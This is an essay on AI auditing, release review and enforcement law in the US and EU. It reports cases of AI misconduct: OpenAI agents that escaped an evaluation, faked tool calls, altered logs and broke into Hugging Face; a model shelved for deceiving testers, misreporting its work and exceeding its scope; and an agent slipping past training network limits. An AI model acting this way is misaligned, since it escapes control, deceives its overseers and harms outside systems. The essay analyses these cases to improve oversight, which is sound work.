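METR had transcripts and interviews, but it couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. It also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, though it could ask for more data and several times received it.

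OpenAI also set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid it. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR says a full investigation would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess the fixes, which could take weeks or months (The Decoder summarises the proposal).

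METR therefore answered none of the three audit questions. It established what the agents had done, and its evidence for that is fairly strong because investigators could trace messages on the board back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Its findings don't show that OpenAI followed its own safety process or that the process was adequate.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public report to 30. METR states at the top of the public report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. This statement is useful because readers who can't see the redactions at least learn whether METR thought they mattered.

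There was so much data that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, with roughly $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided for free. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been Sol. It made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, such as missing a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it.

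TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that the tool, the subject and the funding all came from the same company. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, called the result a "slop-vestigation". METR responds that nobody could have read so much in the time available without AI. That is true, but it is also a reason to allow more time. The cost is also a concern. Six days of computing cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost, though most audits would involve far less data.

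### Who pays and who chooses

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it still had reasons to stay on good terms with the company. In the report, METR admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters.

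The pressure on evaluators comes from access as much as from money. They can't do their work without access to unreleased models, and any developer can withdraw that access without giving a reason. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Personal ties add to the problem. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

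Charging fees would give auditors more resources but make them depend on their clients. In other fields, getting 10% or 15% of fees from a single client often counts as a threat to an auditor's independence. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, with equal fees from each, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. With only a dozen or so such developers, few auditors could stay below these limits without other business. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

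Experience creates a similar conflict. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Long cooling-off periods could therefore leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose letting recent company employees do narrow technical tasks while someone with no stake in the company leads the audit.

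A company that can choose its auditor will tend to avoid one that embarrassed a competitor. A panel convened by California's governor has suggested that state officials could assign auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into alternatives to payment by the audited company. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

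Evaluators' freedom to publish also matters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a framework that Anthropic released in June 2026. Under it, evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. They would have more freedom than under OpenAI's right to remove anything non-public, but how much more would depend on how much a company could label as confidential.

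### Evaluators inside the company

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. NPR describes it as the field's first partnership of this kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed interest in a similar arrangement before OpenAI signed its November agreements with outside groups. At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

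Evaluators who work on a developer's premises don't have to fit their work into the last ten days before a release. They can watch the company make decisions, which is part of what AAL-3 requires, and they may hear about problems before anyone writes them down. However, they may also come to think like the employees they work with.

Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest, because another part of its business promotes the use of Anthropic's tools. The companies' press releases didn't address this. Financial auditors have rules that limit consulting for the clients they audit, and Brundage and colleagues want similar strict boundaries for AI. By that standard, Accenture was a poor choice as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, however good its staff may be.

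Bodkin and colleagues suggest a "comprehension audit", which embedded auditors could do well. They report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so an approval in the records may come from someone who didn't understand what they approved. The auditor selects a piece of research or a change to the training method and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, as in a thesis defence. Those people must know the design thoroughly, but needn't explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows. If they fail, work on that piece and any release that depends on it stops until they can explain it. Repeated failures suspend the team's authority to release anything.

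This would reveal when somebody approved a change without understanding it, which other records, such as logs, can't show. The idea is still a proposal, and auditors would need consistent standards for grading the answers. It also wouldn't show that a design is safe, since people can fully understand a dangerous one.

### California's auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire one. AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a higher status for some of them, called "independent verification organisation". The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements and criteria for this status. CalMatters reports that Newsom has since sped up both laws.

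An applicant will have to show its qualifications and describe the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the organisation has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the company it assesses. The organisation may take payment from that company at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for problems such as false statements in audit reports, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Each organisation must report annually on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance. It can redact sensitive material, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

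The law lets developers keep choosing and paying their auditors, and it states explicitly that nobody has to hire one. A developer could still have a reason to, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system may consider an audit done to a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

SB 813 gives less guidance on whether a process is good enough. The June version would have required a commission to write two standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for systems that substantially exceed it. The signed version removed the commission and the requirement for two standards. It instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. California will therefore have a procedure for deciding who is competent to judge AI systems, but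 may still lack an agreed standard for them to apply.

The European Union, by contrast, has set up a scientific panel under its AI Act. TNW reports that the panel began in June 2026 with 60 independent experts. If a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, the panel can issue an alert that activates the European Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The experts can raise a concern without the developer's cooperation, but someone still has to pay for the computing needed to test a model.

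### Proof of model identity and complete records

An auditor who has tested a model still needs to know that customers are using the same one. The simplest technical check is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the model's weights will almost certainly change the fingerprint. The auditor calculates the fingerprint of the tested model, and the company's servers calculate one for each model they load. If the two match, the weights are the same.

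The company controls the servers and could make them report code other than what they are running. Hardware attestation addresses this by having the chip sign a statement about what it has loaded, using a secret key built into it. The auditor then has to trust the chip instead of the company. At AAL-4, auditors would also take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

The fingerprint would have to cover a model's filters and tool access as well as its weights, because the same model can be much more dangerous with a weaker filter or access to more tools. It would then change with every routine update, so the company would need to record each change and its reason, and the auditor would need to decide which changes require new tests. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true, but they find no consensus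 on how large a change has to be to trigger this.

At AAL-2, auditors would also build a statistical signature from the tested model's answers and check whether the public service's answers match it. If the company sent 5% of requests to a different model, about 60 queries would give a 95% chance that at least one reached that model. Recognising the different model from one answer would be much harder, so the real test would need many more queries. Auditors should use ordinary accounts, in case the company treats known auditors differently.

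It is harder to prove that records are complete. One method is to include a fingerprint of each log entry in the next one. If someone later deletes or edits an entry, the fingerprints no longer match from that point on. The company could recompute all the fingerprints to hide a change, so it would have to give the latest one to the auditor regularly, perhaps every day. The auditor could then check that nobody has since altered the entries up to that fingerprint, but not that the company logged everything in the first place.

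Auditors can look for activity missing from a company's records by comparing them with something the company can't easily hide, such as its computing capacity. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 6.6 million. The other 600,000 might be idle time, failed jobs or an undisclosed training run, and the company would have to show which. Brundage and colleagues consider this accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower levels to take the company's figures on trust. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

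METR's investigation shows that the model itself can also make the records unreliable. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that held the message board by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. In over 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked at least one action, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes METR found were small and obvious experiments.

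METR also tested whether its set of transcripts was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. It estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check couldn't detect agents that had communicated only in other places, and METR did find some communication elsewhere, though probably not much.

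Some of these methods would let auditors work without either side revealing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined that runs an evaluation inside a sealed area of a chip, so the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't see the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, these trials had used only small systems that weren't in production.

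## Who decides on release, and when the check takes place

An audit can confirm a company's evidence, but someone still has to decide whether to release the model. The hypothetical company has a model that succeeds at 22 of 40 hacking tasks, a safety case with a weak claim about its filters, and an auditor who agrees with the test results. Its own executives could approve the release, or the law could make them wait for an outside body's decision.

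In either case, a written procedure has to specify what the company submits and to whom. The submission should include at least the exact version of the model, the test results, the safety case and a list of who will get access. The procedure also has to set a time limit for the review and list the possible decisions. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes five: proceed, proceed with conditions, release to a limited group, wait a fixed time for more evidence, or restrict the model under a named legal power. Reviewers would have to give written reasons for their choice.

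The procedure also has to define which later changes reopen the decision, because companies keep changing models after release. They may loosen a filter, connect new tools, or cut the price, which makes repeated attacks cheaper. In its Advanced AI Framework of June, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers publish a new system card when a model is materially more capable than any they have deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one. A company could avoid this requirement by making many small updates. Ten updates that each make a model 5% more capable make it 63% more capable in total, but the company could argue that none was material. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this with a risk report every six months. A stricter rule would compare each update with the last version that had a full review.

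### Four designs

American companies and officials have tried or proposed four ways to decide on release. The developer can decide under its own safety framework. The government can examine the model early without a stated power to refuse release, as under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An industry-funded body can test the model, as Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in July. Or a public authority can block the release, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged in June.

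| Who checks | What the developer provides | Time for review | Possible answers | What happens after later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Test results and a safety argument, to its own executives | The company chooses | Release, restrict, delay or cancel | Its framework decides |
| Federal agencies (Executive Order 14409) | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | None specified | Nothing specified |
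| Standards body (Hassabis) | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | At first advice, later pass or fail | The body and the developer fix critical flaws together |
| Public authority (Anthropic's June framework) | System cards, risk reports and an outside evaluator's review | No fixed period | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on released models | More capability or weaker safeguards require a new system card |

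The first design is still the default in the United States. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that it leaves decisions affecting the public to a few executives, so the level of safety depends on who is in charge. The White House accord that six companies signed in September adds some structure. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and the companies still decide whether to release their models.

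### Early access without a veto

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access and work with it to choose the trusted partners that get the model next. The order explicitly doesn't authorise a licensing or pre-approval requirement.

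The 30 days were a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. Thirty days contain about 21 business days, and the evaluators' standard AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs 20, which leaves almost no time to fix a problem and test again. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps, such as major developers declining to take part or the definition of a covered model being too narrow. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking.

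Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic had to switch off two models worldwide under a different power, export controls, a legal regime built for physical goods. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard on the newly launched Claude Fable 5 by asking it, in Anthropic's account, to read some code and fix the flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. The commerce secretary placed Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic argued that less capable rival models could do what Fable 5 had done. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* dates the shutdown to 12 June and the return of access to 1 July.

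Companies therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with the voluntary review. De Mooy suspects they have calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The order gives the government no veto, but a company that has seen a competitor's product disappear overnight may still fear losing its own.

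### A body funded by the industry

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a more predictable arrangement, with a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Companies would provide most of its funding. The body would choose benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It could also look for signs of deception. Developers would submit models voluntarily until the tests had proved reliable. After that, they could deploy a model in the United States only if it passed.

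A shared auditing body would fix some of the problems with measurement and auditing. It would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones that developers couldn't train on. Companies also couldn't shop for a lenient auditor, since they would all use the same one. But the large companies would still jointly pay for it, and they share an interest in tests that most models pass.

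During the voluntary phase, a company whose model did badly could release it anyway. TechCentral cites Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who observed that comparable international bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. TechCentral also points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models, and that such a body wouldn't remove the export-control power the government used in June.

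The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea, and Hassabis wanted the body operating before the end of 2026. The September accord instead had each company hire its own auditor.

### A power to block

Amodei's proposal would give the government legal power to stop a dangerous model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's regime. It also contrasts the proposal with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator couldn't block a release.

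The comparison with aviation somewhat overstates the control that Anthropic's June framework would give an agency before release. The FAA must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. Under the framework, a developer would publish the system card when it deploys the model, so the agency might first see the evidence on release day. The agency could act on four grounds: missing documents, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding that a significant risk of catastrophe remains despite the safeguards. One option in the framework would prevent the agency from acting on its own risk assessment, so it would need such a finding from the developer or the evaluator.

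SecureBio got only four days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra and could only publish the shortfall. Under the ground about time and access, the agency could treat such a short evaluation as a violation and seek to stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the problem.

In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would give the government a narrower power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have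 to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

These thresholds specify the size of the harm but, as reported, not its probability. A judge might have to decide whether a 2% chance of $50 billion in damage is enough. It is also hard to prove before release that harm is "imminent", because the harm depends on what future attackers will do. The hypothetical company's model could probably help someone cause $1 billion in damage, but nobody could say who would do it or when.

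Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic has a direct interest in that protection. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would stop the Commerce Department from halting a model on its own and stop other federal agencies from halting one at all. If these limits covered export controls, they would have ruled out the June shutdown. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

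Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July. That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By mid-October, Congress hadn't passed any federal AI law. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Three senators, including the majority leader, were working on a separate bill. Sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

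### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Companies sometimes stop their own releases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

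The same model was better at finishing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and getting it to push through obstacles. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* notes that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and reuse the base model in later versions of GPT-6.

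These reasons all come from OpenAI's account of its own tests. Outsiders couldn't check how often the model misreported its work, what result would have been good enough, or whether OpenAI had set that standard before seeing the results. They also can't tell how many earlier models only just passed.

The case is still decent evidence that an internal process can stop an important product shortly before launch. It is weaker evidence that such a process would stop a dangerous model that works well for customers. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back.

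The outside checks probably wouldn't have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Executive Order 14409 concerns hacking ability and includes no power to refuse a release. The model's faults were probably far below the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. Hassabis's standards body might have caught them, since its tests could look for deception, but it couldn't have prevented the release in its voluntary phase. A law that sets a high threshold for government intervention therefore still depends on companies to apply a lower threshold themselves.

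### When release is too late

All four designs focus mainly on release, but a model can do damage before then. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and got into Hugging Face's systems. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports on a letter in which ten members of Congress describe how the agents organised themselves, faked tool calls and manipulated log files. According to the letter, which FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* also covers, OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for roughly a week. METR later reconstructed the agents' actions from their transcripts and messages.

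A check at release would have come too late, because the agents attacked during a test. A model can even be at its most dangerous during testing. The hypothetical company, for example, runs its hacking tasks on a version without refusal training or filters, which customers would never get. Someone, preferably outside the team that wants the results, therefore needs to approve the sandbox, network restrictions and alarms before the hacking test begins.

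Training needs a similar check, because agents can act on real computers while they learn. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI halted training on its most powerful models in late September after an agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. One response is OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before training continues. Judgements about particular abilities have to wait for the tests, because nobody can fully assess a model that hasn't finished training. But an early check can establish whether the company could contain a model that turned out to be more capable than expected.

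A 30-day review before release also wouldn't cover earlier internal use. A company can use a model for months to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it, often with access to the company's systems. Anthropic's June framework covers part of this period, since developers would have to include internal models in their risk reports if these were substantially riskier than the ones they sell. But a report every six months could arrive long after the company had started using the model. A stricter rule would require a decision before a model first gets access to sensitive systems or can act without supervision.

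Federal agencies have begun to address the earlier stages, but only with voluntary guidance. In October, they published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these include watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The FRONTIER Act would go further, because its power to suspend a company would cover development as well as release.

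An opinion article in the Observer defends the focus on release. It argues that AI companies, like drug companies, should be free to experiment in their laboratories but face a strict check before selling the result, which would protect the public without holding up research. The analogy works less well for AI agents connected to the internet because, unlike a compound in a locked laboratory, they could break into another company's systems before release. Drug companies also need permission to test a compound on people, well before they sell it.

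### What wider use reveals

Holding a model back until it seems safe also has a drawback, because some flaws appear only when many people use it. Outside researchers found the Fable 5 weakness after launch. A longer review might have found it before release, but no review team can try everything that millions of users will try.

Staged release is a compromise in which the company gives the model to a small group, watches what happens, and expands access if the results are good. The hypothetical company could start with 100 vetted security firms that each make 10,000 requests a day. After three days and three million requests without a failure, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in a million, or about 10 failures a day at 10 million daily requests. The upper bound from the earlier test of 10,000 clean trials was 3,000 failures a day. The firms' requests also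 come from real work, so the model is less likely to respond as if it were being tested.

That calculation holds only if the company notices every failure and later users resemble the first ones. Vetted firms don't behave like criminals, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filters resist a determined attack. A failure can also take longer than three days to become visible. Each stage therefore needs written conditions for moving to the next, and a person with the authority to return to the previous one. The company could, for example, require a new round of test attacks on the filters and 30 days without a serious incident before it opens the model to the public.

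A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so publication has to count as the final stage of an open-weight release, and any trial with a smaller group has to come first.

The United States has already tried something like this. De Mooy describes a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 under the informal process that preceded the federal framework. About 100 organisations were approved for early access, without published criteria. Early access can help firms defend their networks or build products before their competitors can. Small companies and independent researchers may have little chance of getting on the list, although they might find flaws that large companies miss.

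### Secret criteria

The federal framework that followed had the same problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished it by the August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Conner reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read it are large, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

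There are good security reasons to keep part of the review secret. If the tests were published, developers could train on the answers, and hostile governments might learn which attacks American agencies consider most dangerous and which they overlook. The review also collects sensitive information about models in federal systems, and the Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target it.

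De Mooy accepts that some details should be classified, but argues that a review without published thresholds, time limits and possible outcomes is official discretion rather than a process. A company can't prepare for a rule it hasn't read, or effectively appeal a decision without knowing the reasons. Officials could also be harsher on a company they dislike, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

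Export controls offer a precedent for publishing a rule while keeping the tests secret. For decades, the government has announced which strengths of encryption and which kinds of computer hardware it controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise announce, without revealing its test programs, that it reviews any AI model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. De Mooy also proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

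The argument for publishing the categories, deadlines and outcomes seems strong, because none of them would help an attacker much. Publishing a precise capability threshold is harder to justify, since a developer could aim to stay just below it. Officials could publish an approximate threshold and keep the power to review a model slightly below it, provided they give reasons each time.

De Mooy also wants developers to be free to release a model when the time limit expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. That would prevent officials from delaying a release indefinitely, but the review would then depend on having enough staff. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A developer facing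 such a small team could answer its questions slowly until the deadline passed. The time limit would therefore have to pause while the developer owed the reviewers information.

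## Penalties, court orders and other means of enforcement

A government that can't block a release has to rely on consequences for companies that break the rules. Someone must prove the breach, and the consequences must be severe enough that companies would rather comply.

The state's lawyers would need different evidence to prove that a developer had no process, failed to follow its process, misdescribed it, or followed an inadequate one. If the hypothetical company had never published a safety framework, the lawyers could show this from its website. If only six of the ten promised testers had finished their 50 hours attacking the filters, the lawyers would need the contracts and session logs, which the company holds. If the company then announced that all ten had finished, the lawyers would have to prove that the statement was false, and perhaps also that the company had no good reason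 to believe it.

An inadequate process is the hardest failure to prove. Suppose all ten testers finish and find nothing, the company releases the model, and two weeks later a criminal gets past the filters and shuts down a hospital's computers. The state would have to argue that 500 hours of testing was too little. The company would reply that it did everything it promised, that some competitors test less, and that no amount of testing finds every weakness. If the law doesn't define adequate testing, the court can judge the 500 hours only by the opinions of experts, who disagree. The attack doesn't prove that the process was inadequate, because even a good process sometimes fails, and companies with bad ones can go years without an accident.

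A law can set the missing standard as a fixed minimum, such as 2,000 hours of testing. It can also require reasonable care and let a court compare the company with careful developers, though this works poorly if the whole industry tests too little.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, deals with the first three kinds of breach and mostly leaves out the fourth. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

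A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set a maximum for thresholds or a minimum standard for safeguards, and it doesn't require an audit. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

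The company must publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company also sends confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

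The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

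Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the July attack on Hugging Face fell outside this definition. The attack caused no known injuries. The agents faked some of their actions, which sounds like the fourth kind of incident, but someone would still have to show that this made a disaster on that scale materially more likely.

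SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, their management of it or, for large developers, their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If an engineer at the hypothetical company loosened a filter without telling the managers, and they announced that the released model had passed its tests, the company might well be exempt. A regulator would need internal messages to show that the managers knew.

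SB 53 gives the state little power to look for such messages. It creates no inspectors and no right to test a model. Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the full versions for five years, but the law doesn't give the state routine access to them, so the attorney general has to use general powers of investigation to get them.

Employees may therefore be the best source of evidence. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports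 a concern monthly updates. But the protection covers a fairly small group, and amendments removed contractors from it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Outside testers could be excluded, even though they might be the first to notice that a company had cut their hours.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million in the same round of amendments. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid false statements. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a company that leaves out a required assessment for six months might have committed one violation or many.

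### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a higher penalty for repeat offenders. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which California's law does not. An auditor who reads the session logs could discover that only six testers had finished. Californian officials would probably learn this only from an employee or an investigation.

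The EU's AI Act gives an authority far more power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on companies that make general-purpose models.

| Law | Main duties | Evidence the authority can get | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments at each release | Published documents, confidential summaries on internal use, incident reports within 15 days, reports from employees | Up to $1 million per violation |
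| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Incident reports within 72 hours; filings with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU, AI Act (Commission powers since August 2026) | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | Documents and information on request; access to the model for the Commission's own evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |

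The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and their access can include its source code. It can fine a company that refuses access or supplies misleading information, even if the model turns out to be safe. This makes it harder for a company to benefit from hiding evidence.

The AI Act also comes closer to covering an inadequate process. Its duty to reduce systemic risk is separate from a company's own framework, so the Commission can argue that a company followed its framework and still broke the law. The Code of Practice can guide that judgement, but it lets companies set their own risk tiers, so the Commission would still have to explain why a tier was too lax. The Commission must also give the company a hearing before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

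There is very little enforcement history. The Commission's powers were only a few months old in November 2026, New York's law hadn't taken effect, and no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known. A detailed accusation in California, though, shows what a case under SB 53 might look like.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model on cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give the model a tier from one to three in each category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at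 least three times.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework describes how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older document has no assessment for loss of control, a danger to which OpenAI's agents had just drawn attention.

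This would be an unusually easy breach to investigate, because most of the evidence is public. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it seems to have left the results out of reports that must summarise them. Its best defence is probably that the older assessments are the same work under different labels. That argument is plausible for hacking, where OpenAI rated Astra at its highest level, but it is harder to make for loss of control if the older framework doesn't cover it.

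Even if the state won on every count, it would have proved only that OpenAI omitted a step it had promised to take, not that any of the models was too dangerous to release. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if the court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted one for each missing tier.

### When a penalty deters

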